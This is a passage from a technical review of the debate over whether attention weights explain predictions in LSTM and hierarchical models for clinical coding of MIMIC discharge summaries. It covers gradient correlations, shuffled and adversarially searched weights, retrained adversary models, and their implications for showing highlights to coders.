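where ∂hⱼ/∂xₜ is the response of the hidden state at position j to a small change in word t, and w is the output vector. In a Bi-LSTM, a word can influence every hidden state, so its importance depends on the attention weights at all positions. In the averaging encoder, word t influences only its own hidden state, and the sum reduces to αₜ multiplied by |w · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ|.

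The attention weight is therefore one of the two factors of the gradient in the averaging encoder, so a fairly high tau is almost guaranteed. The tau values of 0.68 and 0.81 show how well the weights agree with the gradients when the encoder doesn't mix information between words. They don't independently confirm that attention identifies the important words, even in that model.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) dispute other parts of the study but find the correlation experiments convincing. Later researchers have been less sure and raised two main objections.

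### Are gradients the right standard?

A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which of them is wrong. Jain and Wallace accept this and write that they do not regard gradients or deletions as "ground truth". But they argue that users of attention should worry if it agrees poorly with several measures that have a clear meaning.

The gradient is computed with the attention weights held fixed, so it leaves out any effect a word has on the prediction by drawing attention to itself or to other words. Leave-one-out importance includes these effects, because the model computes new weights after each deletion. It gave nearly the same results, which is good evidence that the findings don't depend on holding the weights fixed.

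However, deletion can make important words look unimportant when a text is redundant, which is a particular problem for discharge summaries. A diabetic patient's summary may mention diabetes under past medical history and again in the discharge diagnosis, and list insulin among the medications. Deleting any one of these words may hardly change the prediction because the others remain, so a model that rightly gave them all large weights would score badly. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, describe both the diabetes and the anaemia summaries as highly redundant.

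Madsen and colleagues also tested attention and gradients separately on the same tasks with the same kind of Bi-LSTM. They masked the words each method ranked highest, retrained the model and checked whether it did worse than after random masking. A score of zero means it did no worse than after random masking. On diabetes, attention scored 66.5%, and the gradient measure closest to the one Jain and Wallace used scored 33.7%. A simpler gradient measure scored 57.4%, which is not clearly different from attention's score. On anaemia, attention scored 7.6%, and these two gradient measures scored 1% or less.

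If gradients are less faithful than attention, disagreement between the two is weak evidence against attention. The method involves retraining, so these scores describe a type of model rather than a single trained copy, but they still raise serious doubts about using gradients as the standard. They do not show that attention is faithful on the anaemia task, where no method did much better than chance. Some researchers now combine the two signals. On clinical time series from MIMIC-IV, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) reports that attention weighted by gradients was consistently the most faithful method.

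In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) questioned the practice of judging one explanation by how well it agrees with another. They compared attention with LIME and several methods based on gradients or similar calculations. For a transformer, the average rank correlation (tau) among the other methods was only 0.11, so they provided no common standard for judging attention. In a longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they advised researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention.

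That advice is sound for transformers, but their own figures are less reassuring for a Bi-LSTM that classifies a single text, as in the two coding tasks. On film reviews, tau was 0.65 between LIME, which masks words and uses no gradients, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Attention had a tau of only 0.20 with LIME and 0.22 with integrated gradients. Because two such different methods agree with each other much more than either agrees with attention, it is reasonable to doubt attention, although both methods could be missing the same thing.

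### Noise from irrelevant words

The other main objection is that Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally. A coder wants to know whether "insulin" outranks "the", but in a 1,858-word summary, most pairs consist of two words that barely matter.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, have a neat example, in which two methods explain why a model judged a seven-word sentence to be positive:

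| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The methods broadly agree, because both attribute the prediction to "great". But they rank the first six words in opposite orders, which makes 15 discordant pairs and 6 concordant ones, so tau is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores instead of their order, is 0.99.

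Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection and gave two answers. First, noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and deletions, but those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Second, noise should also reduce the correlations for the averaging encoder, but those were high.

Both answers are weaker than they look. Gradients and deletions both measure how the output responds to a change in a word, so they are likely to rank even the unimportant words similarly. In the averaging encoder, the attention weight is a factor in the gradient, which helps attention and gradients agree on the unimportant words too. The comparisons show that tau can be high in long texts. But attention in the Bi-LSTM may still rank the few important words correctly and the hundreds of others differently, which would be harmless to a coder. Jain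 and Wallace admit that agreement might be strong for the top words only, but they did not measure this because they saw no good way to decide how many words to include.

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary LSTMs with attention on the same two coding tasks. The average Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.65 for diabetes and 0.63 for anaemia. With integrated gradients, it was 0.55 and 0.43. These figures suggest moderate agreement about which words matter most, but they are not directly comparable with the values of tau, since the measures have different scales and the models were not identical. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson's correlation on their own tasks and got results similar to those with tau, so changing the measure doesn't always show closer agreement.

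Noise therefore probably explains only part of the low correlation. Even at a Pearson correlation of 0.65, one set of scores accounts for less than half of the variation in the other.

Jain and Wallace also took the absolute value of each gradient, so a word that counts strongly against diabetes is rated as important as one that counts strongly for it. A better correlation measure would not solve this problem. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) criticises faithfulness tests generally for checking the size of a word's effect but ignoring its direction. A model could therefore pass the correlation test even if its highlights present evidence against a code as support for it.

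The weights may also describe hidden states better than words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compared attention weights with how much information the hidden states contained about the model's output. For a Bi-LSTM with the same type of attention, agreement between the two averaged 0.92 on a version of tau that gives more influence to large weights. The comparison used weights averaged over a whole test set, which makes agreement easier, but the result fits Jain and Wallace's explanation that the recurrent network mixes words.

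### Shuffling the weights

In their second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in a trained model and observed the effect on its prediction, without using any other measure of importance.

In the simpler version, the model processes a summary as usual, and the experimenters store its hidden states, weights and prediction. They then shuffle the weights, so that the largest weight might move from "diabetes" to "ambulating". They keep the hidden states fixed and recalculate only the weighted average and the output. After 100 shuffles, they take the median change in the prediction, measured by total variation distance.

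If one word has most of the weight and the model depends on the hidden state there, shuffling the weights should change the prediction a lot. For many texts, it made little difference. In one example from Jain and Wallace, a negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the test on ordinary LSTMs and also found little change on several datasets.

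If the prediction changes in this test, the positions of the weights must have mattered. An unchanged prediction is harder to interpret, because it also occurs when all the hidden states support the answer equally.

### Searching for different weights

A random shuffle might miss weights that would tell a very different story about the same prediction, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. This required a measure of how different two sets of weights are, for which they chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For weights α and α′, with m as their average at each position, it is

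JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α, m) + ½ KL(α′, m)

KL(α, m) = Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ / mₜ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Comparing each set with the average keeps the result finite even when some weights are zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no position has a nonzero weight in both sets. In one chunk of a note, for example, HA-GRU put a weight of 0.94 on "fibrillation" and 0.06 on "coumadin". Exchanging the two weights would give a divergence of 0.47.

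The search for adversarial attention has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and store its hidden states, attention weights and prediction.
2. Create several alternative sets of weights and adjust them gradually to increase their divergence from the original and from one another. Apply a penalty whenever a set moves the prediction by more than 0.01.
3. Use each finished set to calculate a new weighted average and prediction from the stored hidden states.
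4. Discard any set that moves the prediction by more than 0.01, and record the largest divergence from the original among the rest.

Jain and Wallace set the limit at 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. Large original weights made this only slightly harder. In the film review, the search moved the highlight from "waste" to "was", and the probability was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either heat map as the explanation is misleading.

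It is less surprising that such weights exist when one looks at the last step of the model. In a yes-or-no task, the search can adjust a separate weight for every word but has to preserve only one number. Take the earlier example of a note with three sentences, whose projections onto the output vector were 0.5, 3.0 and −1.0. The original weights gave a logit of 1.10, and so do quite different ones:

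| Sentence | Projection | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.475 |

The sentence with the largest weight now has a weight of zero, and the prediction is identical. With two thousand words, there are far more ways to change the weights without changing the prediction. These alternatives show that the prediction didn't require the original weights, but not that those weights misrepresent the original calculation, in which A contributed 0.30.

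The limit of 0.01 is also more lenient when the model is confident. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the logit, the model's internal score, by only 0.04, while moving it from 0.001 to 0.011 changes the logit by 2.4. The search can therefore change the logit considerably for a text like the film review and still count the prediction as unchanged.

The argument about "waste" and "was" has another gap, because the search does not change the hidden states. In a Bi-LSTM, the state at "was" may carry the information that "waste" occurs later in the review, so both sets of weights could give the model the same evidence from different positions. If so, the model is not reaching the same answer from an irrelevant word, but a reader who sees "was" in red on the heat map still cannot tell that it stands for "waste".

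Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search detaches the weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace concede that the network might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a text may have several good explanations, of which attention provides one. In that case, they would want the model to highlight all of them. This seems too strict for coding, because a coder who has found "type 2 diabetes" in the discharge diagnosis does not need every other mention of it, though an engineer who wants to know what the model would do without that phrase would need the other mentions.

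The experiments refute the claim that the model made its prediction because it distributed its attention in one particular way, but not the weaker claim that the highlighted positions were among those the model used.

### The diabetic patients

The diabetes task was the clearest exception. When the model predicted that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction substantially, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved the prediction through adversarial search. Such weights were easy to find when the model predicted no diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability drops when these words get too little attention.

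This makes sense medically. A summary that supports the code probably contains "diabetes", "insulin" or an abbreviation such as "DM2", so moving the weight to the description of a wound removes most of the evidence from the average. A summary without diabetes usually has no phrase that rules it out, so the model can give any set of ordinary words the largest weights and still predict no diabetes. The prediction should therefore be stable in these notes, even if the model's weights are perfectly faithful.

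Jain and Wallace correctly describe the diabetic patients as an exception across their tasks. For clinical coding, though, this exception is more relevant than their general finding, because a coding program shows highlights for the codes it suggests, and users don't need them for the thousands it rejects. Diabetes is also a fairly typical coding question, in which a few words often determine the answer.

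We cannot generalise from this one code, because diabetes has a distinctive vocabulary. In the anaemia task, some words might support each answer, but Jain and Wallace do not discuss that task separately in these experiments. The result also concerns hidden states, so it does not prove that the model relied on the word "insulin" itself.

The same patients had the lowest average correlation in either coding task, with a tau of 0.38, compared with 0.47 for those predicted not to have diabetes. Attention therefore did worst on the correlation test for the same summaries on which it did best in the other two tests. The noise objection probably explains this. If the model's decision depends on a handful of words, the order of the other 1,850 determines nearly all of tau but reveals very little about the explanation.

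### Readmission, mortality and surgical complications

Later in 2019, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace applied the same tests to a wider range of clinical predictions, in the study that had raised early doubts about attention over clinical notes. They used MIMIC-III for three tasks:

- Readmission: whether a patient would return within 30 days of leaving intensive care.
- Mortality: whether a patient would die within a year, judging from all notes except the discharge summary.
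- Phenotyping: which of 25 conditions a patient had, including heart failure, pneumonia and diabetes.

They also used records of 7,174 hip or knee surgery patients from Massachusetts General Hospital to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days because of complications. The texts in all tasks were long, with average lengths between about 2,600 and 3,900 tokens.

The correlations between attention and gradients were similar to those in the earlier study or lower. The projection encoder here is the same design as the averaging encoder, and where there are two figures, the second is for patients with the outcome:

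| Task | Tau, Bi-LSTM | Tau, projection encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37 and 0.38 | 0.65 and 0.64 |
| Mortality | 0.33 and 0.35 | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Knee surgery | 0.38 and 0.49 | 0.65 and 0.60 |
| Hip surgery | 0.24 and 0.33 | 0.59 and 0.55 |
| Phenotyping | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Of these tasks, phenotyping is the most similar to coding. Its figure is tied for lowest with the Bi-LSTM and is the highest with the projection encoder. The model uses one set of weights for all 25 conditions, as HAN does for all its classes.

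Shuffled and adversarial weights left the predictions unchanged in a large majority of cases. In one published example, adversarial weights moved the output only from 0.694 to 0.699. Surprisingly, this held for every type of encoder, including the projection encoder, whose weights agreed well with gradients, so a model can evidently do well on the correlation test and badly on the adversarial test. The reason may be that long notes offer many combinations of words that lead to the same prediction. Mixing of words in the hidden states can't explain the projection encoder's result, because its hidden states do not mix words.

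The three researchers conclude that treating the weights as explanations is unwarranted. Their case is stronger for these tasks than for diabetes, but it is still mostly a case against presenting one heat map as *the* reason for a prediction. Forecasts of death or readmission differ from coding in that a patient's risk usually depends on many small signs scattered through the record, and no single phrase justifies the forecast.

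### Weights from a simpler model

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace also tested replacement weights that had a meaning of their own. They trained a logistic regression on word counts. Its coefficient for each word is a log-odds value, the amount by which the word raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. They took the absolute value for each word in a note and applied the softmax function to get attention weights. Words that strongly predict either survival or death therefore get large weights, and a word gets the same weight wherever it appears in the note.

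They used these log-odds weights in two ways. In one version, they trained the LSTM with normal attention and replaced the attention weights only at test time. In the other, they used the log-odds weights throughout training, so the LSTM never learned its own attention. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

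| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM, no attention | LSTM, attention | Log-odds weights at test time | Log-odds weights from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Mortality | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Phenotyping | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

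Attention raised the LSTM's AUC by 8 to 13 points, with an average of 10. This large gain was only enough to match logistic regression, which ignores word order. For these tasks, a hospital that wanted an explanation could use the simpler model and read its coefficients, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Replacing the learned weights at test time often made little difference, although the new weights could be very unlike the old ones. In another example, the output changed from 0.798 to 0.800. For the surgical tasks, even the small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the test sets contain only 48 patients with complications after knee surgery and 75 after hip surgery.

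However, "little difference" understates the loss on the other tasks. Phenotyping lost five points of AUC. The loss was larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to rare outcomes and fell from 0.58 to 0.48 for phenotyping and from 0.47 to 0.41 for mortality. In phenotyping, the task most like coding, the learned weights clearly contained information that the log-odds weights did not.

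The second version is weaker evidence about explanation because an LSTM trained with log-odds weights from the start is a different model, so its accuracy does not show how the original works. It does show that an LSTM can be about as accurate without learning where to attend, as long as something else directs it to predictive words. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model's learned weights are the only sensible ones, or the ones a doctor should trust.

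### Flat models and hierarchical ones

Both studies used flat models, with one recurrent network and one attention layer for the whole text. Their results do not transfer directly to HA-GRU or HLAN, and it isn't obvious whether those models would do better or worse.

HLAN has an advantage for highlighting words because it processes a note in short chunks, so a word's hidden state cannot contain information from a thousand words away. If the mixing of information between words is the main reason for the low correlations, HLAN's word weights might agree better with gradients and deletions. But changing the word weights in one chunk can also change the hidden states of the other chunks and the sentence weights, so an experimenter would have to decide which of these to hold fixed.

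The tests need almost no adaptation for the sentence weights, because the last step of HLAN is the same kind of weighted sum. One would store up to 100 hidden states for a note and a code, shuffle their weights and recalculate the probability, which takes a fraction of a second. The papers that introduced HA-GRU and HLAN include highlighted notes but no such test. Based on the diabetes results, the test would be best reported separately for the codes that the model assigns, since a coder would see highlights only for those.

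## Retraining models to test the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Wiegreffe had helped build the coding model CAML. They accepted that attention agrees poorly with gradients and deletions, but they thought the shuffled and adversarial weights proved little because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without retraining the models. They therefore trained new models on six of the original tasks, including diabetes and anaemia, using the same kind of Bi-LSTM with one attention layer.

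### Two objections to swapped weights

Their first objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. A small component computes them from the hidden states, and training adjusts this component together with the layers before and after it. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text. Their search showed that the output layer could reach the same answer from other weights, but not that any trained model would compute those weights.

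*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) supports the idea that a model's parts depend on each other. In one experiment, only the attention layer of a randomly initialised classifier was trained. The resulting attention weights poorly matched those from normal training. The paper concludes that a model can learn which words matter for the output without learned attention, but cannot learn attention without learning which words matter.

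Still, changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed is a normal way to find out what that part does. The objection limits what swapping the weights can prove, but it doesn't make the experiment meaningless.

The second objection is that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". Many sets of attention weights can lead a yes-or-no model to the same number, but the model still used one of them. They point out that shuffling the weights had more effect in the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles, where the output is not a single number.

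This exchange began as a pair of blog posts. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) discussed it in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*. Jain had agreed that a trained component produces the weights and that a prediction can have several valid causes. He then asked why, in that case, people print heat maps for a few examples, and whether attention weights show which of the valid causes the model used.

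That last point is hard to answer. The second objection shows that a highlight *may* be right even though another would fit the prediction equally well, but finding out whether it is right takes other evidence.

### Equal weights for every word

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained a version of the Bi-LSTM in which every hidden state always had the same weight and compared its F1 with that of the normal model:

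| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention made the most difference on the two clinical tasks. It added less than one point on the bottom three tasks, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two from their other tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The original study's most dramatic numbers, its weakest correlations, came from the hockey and baseball posts, a task in which attention hardly matters.

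Comparing F1 with and without learned attention is a sensible way to choose tasks but a less convincing test of explanations. A model with learned attention uses its weights in every prediction, so they could be perfectly faithful even on a task where another model does as well without them. A gain in F1 shows that the weights help, but not that they fall on the words the model relied on.

Similar comparisons of hierarchical models have had mixed results. HAN performed only slightly better with attention than with plain averaging. HiLAT's performance fell far more when Liu and colleagues averaged its chunks, but hardly at all when they took the largest values across chunks. Models that code long notes may therefore need some way to single out passages, but not necessarily learned weights.

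### The same model from different random seeds

Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Two copies of a model trained with different seeds can make nearly the same predictions and still have different attention weights. Jain and Wallace had not measured how much attention varies between seeds, so nobody could tell whether their adversarial weights were unusually different from the originals.

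For each task, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and measured how far their attention weights diverged from the base model's. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film reviews, but in the diabetes task they varied a great deal for patients without the code. The adversarial search had also found very different weights for these patients, but that result is less impressive if changing the seed can have a similar effect.

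Madhyastha and Jain (2019; Rishabh Jain, not the Sarthak Jain of the original study) examined this variation in more detail in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*. They trained convolutional networks and Bi-LSTMs with ten seeds each, using Jain and Wallace's code and most of the same datasets. The Bi-LSTMs' accuracy averaged 87.7% on diabetes (standard deviation 1.4 points) and 91.6% on anaemia (standard deviation 0.5), but their attention was much less consistent. Across the study, between 40% and 60% of the most important words typically changed with the seed, and diabetes was especially unstable.

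Part of that figure comes from comparing the top 20% of words in each text. In an average diabetes summary, that is about 370 words, most of which probably have negligible weights. But diabetes also stood out on relative entropy, in which words with large weights count for more.

It is less clear whether instability makes attention unfaithful. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that it does, and they cite Wiegreffe and Pinter as having shown that attention is unstable. This reading of Wiegreffe and Pinter is selective, given how stable the weights were on short film reviews. The argument also assumes that two copies with the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse. If one copy of a diabetes model has learned to rely on "insulin" and another on "metformin", their weights should differ, and an explanation that was identical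 for both would be wrong about at least one.

Madhyastha and Jain found evidence for this possibility, although they did not present it that way. Gradient explanations varied across seeds in much the same pattern as attention, and so did LIME explanations, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. If three such different methods all change with the seed, the models themselves have probably changed. The variation could also be noise that affects all three methods, but it is not specific to attention. In Edin and colleagues' coding model, however, agreement with human-marked evidence varied more between training runs for attention than for gradients.

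Highlights are specific to one trained copy of a model. If a hospital's coding department retrains its model on this year's notes, it may get nearly the same codes with different words highlighted. A coder who had learned to read the old highlights would then have to learn to read the new ones, even if both sets were faithful.

### A whole model trained to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main experiment was a stricter version of the adversarial search. They no longer looked for new weights one text at a time, and trained a complete second model to copy the base model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

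loss = TVD(pₐ, p_b) − λ KL(αₐ, α_b)

The subscript a stands for the adversarial model and b for the base model, p is a prediction, and α is a set of attention weights. The first term penalises any difference in the predictions, and the second rewards a difference in attention. λ determines how much the second term counts. The adversarial model has to use one set of learned parameters for every text, so training can't choose attention weights separately to suit each text.

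These are some of the results, with divergence on the Jensen-Shannon scale, which ends at 0.693:

| λ | Diabetes F1 | Diabetes divergence | Anaemia F1 | Anaemia divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.779 | 0.098 | 0.936 | 0.056 |
| 0.0001 | 0.781 | 0.385 | 0.937 | 0.090 |
| 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.938 | 0.194 |
| 0.0005 | 0.759 | 0.494 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.938 | 0.576 |
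| 0.01 | 0.643 | 0.693 | 0.872 | 0.693 |

With λ at 0.0002, the diabetes model had the same F1 as the base model, 0.775, and its attention diverged from the base model's by 0.409 on average. Moving 59% of the weight in a note to words that had none, and leaving the rest where it was, would give the same divergence. Individual predictions changed by only 0.015 on average. On anaemia, attention could diverge further, to 0.576, with no loss of F1.

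So Jain and Wallace were right that very different attention weights can accompany nearly the same predictions, and this holds even when a trained model has to compute the weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this, writing that it should give pause to anyone who expects attention to supply "one true, faithful interpretation".

They also found that the original search had exaggerated the effect. For a similar change in predictions, it reached much larger divergences than any trained adversary. In a film review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the original method moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread noticeable weight over several words.

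Two other rows of the table support attention as an explanation. With λ at 0, the second model was trained only to copy the base model's predictions, yet its weights ended up close to the base model's. In the last row, the model was forced to attend almost completely differently from the original, and its F1 is lower than with equal weights for every word (0.643 against 0.706 on diabetes, and 0.872 against 0.899 on anaemia). This would be odd if the words the model usually attends to were arbitrary.

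The average of 0.409 also doesn't show whether divergence differs between patients with and without diabetes. About 80% of the diabetes test notes belong to patients without the code, whose attention varies with the seed anyway. A divergence of 0.50 for them and 0.05 for the diabetic patients would give nearly the same average. Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the two groups separately, and the predictions for diabetic patients began to change early as attention diverged. Wiegreffe and Pinter would expect this pattern if the weights were hard to replace, and it agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding that these patients were the exception.

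This is the best evidence in the exchange for using attention in coding, since coders see highlights mainly for the codes a model assigns, but it is not conclusive. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe gave two readings of a steep curve like this one. Attention may be hard to manipulate, which would support using it as an explanation, or the differences in prediction may be too small, and the variation between seeds too large, to support that conclusion.

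A trained adversary also has a limitation, because it is a different model. If it attends to "metformin" where the base model attends to "insulin", each model's weights may correctly describe its own calculation. Jain and Wallace kept the base model but gave it weights it would not have computed, while Wiegreffe and Pinter used weights that another model did compute. Neither experiment settles whether the base model's weights describe the base model's calculation, and the LSTMs that Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace trained with fixed log-odds weights don't settle it either.

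### Lending the weights to a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a small network that processes each word without information from its neighbours, then averages the results using weights supplied from outside. They supplied these weights for every text, in both training and testing. If the Bi-LSTM's weights pick out informative words, the small network should do well with them.

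| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base Bi-LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial Bi-LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The difference is large on diabetes. Labelling every patient diabetic would give an F1 of 0.33, so the small network learned rather little with equal weights. It reached 0.753 with the Bi-LSTM's attention weights, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own. The full Bi-LSTM with equal weights scored only 0.706, so on this task the Bi-LSTM's attention weights helped more than processing words in context.

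The weights therefore carry information about which words are useful for the task. The table shows that they are not arbitrary, and it contradicts the claim, sometimes taken from the title of the original paper, that attention is meaningless. But it does not show that the weights are faithful to how the Bi-LSTM makes its predictions, because the small network learned what each word indicates without using the Bi-LSTM's hidden states. If the Bi-LSTM put its weight on "insulin" but drew on information about "diabetes" stored in the hidden state for "insulin", the small network would still do well with the word "insulin".

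The small network can also score well when the weights don't favor meaningful words, because the Bi-LSTM processes the whole note before it sets them. If the Bi-LSTM put all its weight on "mg" for diabetic patients and on "the" for everyone else, the small network would learn to predict diabetes from "mg", although neither word is evidence of diabetes. Bai and colleagues provoked this kind of shortcut with their four added tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not rule it out, but their results suggest that it doesn't happen automatically. Their adversarial weights also came from models that had processed the whole text, yet these weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews.

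The adversarial result on diabetes, 0.503, calls for caution because Wiegreffe and Pinter took those weights from the model with λ at 0.001, which itself had an F1 of only 0.690. They did not run this test on the adversary that matched the base model's 0.775. Its weights were closer to the originals and might have done much better. The long film reviews are a fairer comparison because the adversary there matched the base model (0.905 against 0.902). Its weights still gave the small network only 0.700.

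Anaemia is the exception, with adversarial weights as useful as the original ones (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, in which most patients have the chronic form and a few predictive words are hard for an adversary to avoid. They argue that these features kept the adversary closer to the base model than in the other tasks, with a divergence of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61.

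That explanation seems weak, because a divergence of 0.58 is still a large change, and the gap between 0.58 and 0.61 is small next to the gap between 0.932 and 0.700. The task itself may matter more. Labelling every patient chronic would give an F1 of 0.78, and equal weights gave 0.873, so many words in these summaries must help to separate acute from chronic anaemia. Two models could therefore attend to largely different words and both classify patients well. This fits with Madsen and colleagues, who describe the summaries as highly redundant and found that masking the top-ranked words barely reduced performance on this task.

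If so, both heat maps for anaemia would be what Wiegreffe and Pinter meant by *an* explanation. Each would point to real evidence, and a coder could use either. Jain's question is also hardest to answer for anaemia, because the highlighted words can be relevant whether or not the model used them.

### What each side wanted from an explanation

Much of the dispute is over what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter review several definitions, some of which treat an explanation as a plausible story about a decision, like the reasons people give for their past actions. Under these definitions, several explanations can be acceptable at once, so the existence of adversarial weights does not rule out the original weights as an explanation. The proper test is to ask people to judge the explanations, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Mullenbach and colleagues did this with physicians in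 their study of CAML, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their own results do not invalidate work of that kind.

Jain and Wallace used a stricter definition of explanation, asking whether the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the demand for a single explanation, or a few closely related ones, is well defined under this definition. If a model can produce the same prediction with many different sets of weights, inspecting the weights does not reveal how its inputs lead to its outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained proper adversarial models.

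The two objections differ in strength. The objection that another explanation doesn't make the first one false is strong if one wants a plausible account, but much weaker if one wants to know what the model depended on. The objection about swapped weights matters for the strict definition, but Wiegreffe and Pinter still found adversaries after correcting for it.

In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) concluded that how faithfully attention explains predictions depends on the task and dataset, and they warned against a general verdict.

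### Replies since 2019

Bibal and colleagues collect the replies up to 2022, which disagree with each other. Ju and colleagues sided with Wiegreffe and Pinter and argued that manipulating a model's weights is meaningless because the result no longer counts as a trained model. Grimsley and colleagues went further, on philosophical grounds. A causal explanation requires that one can change the supposed cause and leave everything else alone, and they argue that nobody can isolate attention from the rest of a network like this. On their view, weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, and experiments that assume otherwise fail because of how they are designed.

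This claim seems too sweeping for the last layer of a model like HLAN, where one can change a sentence weight alone and calculate the new logit exactly. It is still a good reason not to treat the result as a statement about the words in the note.

Vashishth and colleagues, also in the survey, compared tasks that involve one text with tasks that involve two. For single-text tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, they found that attention acts as a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through, and that the weights do not explain the model's reasoning. For two-text tasks, such as translation, changing the learned weights seriously harmed performance, and attention agreed better with other measures of importance. Coding a discharge summary involves only one text, so it belongs with the tasks where they found that the weights are not explanations. Their models included HAN,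 so this reply bears most directly on hierarchical networks. However, HAN has one set of weights for all classes, and the separate weights in HLAN might behave differently. The diabetes result is another reason not to apply the rule too strictly, because the weights of a single-text model were hard to replace for patients with the diabetes code.

The survey also covers work showing that developers can train a model so that its attention misrepresents what it uses.

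No theory has settled whether attention weights explain predictions, as Lopardo and colleagues observed in 2024. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, and notes that the 2019 studies mostly tested classifiers and relied on altering the weights to see how much the output changed.

Jain and Wiegreffe, the two first authors, have largely reconciled their views. They gave a joint talk at a workshop whose organisers had asked researchers with conflicting results to work out what they agreed on, according to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*. They agreed that both studies had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that whether attention explains predictions depends on the dataset and the model. They concluded that attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under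 certain conditions. But they thought attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions on the tasks that now interest most researchers, partly because a large transformer has so much of it. By their count, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model processing 100 tokens produces about 160,000 separate attention patterns. HLAN is far easier to test because it has one word-level and one sentence-level set of weights for each code.

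## Deleting words and sentences

If a highlighted phrase led a model to assign a code, deleting the phrase from the note should make the model less confident in that code. The phrase alone should also be enough, or nearly enough, for the model to assign the code. Anyone with a trained model can check both by editing the text and rerunning the model. These checks test the same model that produced the highlight, unlike tests that use retrained adversaries.

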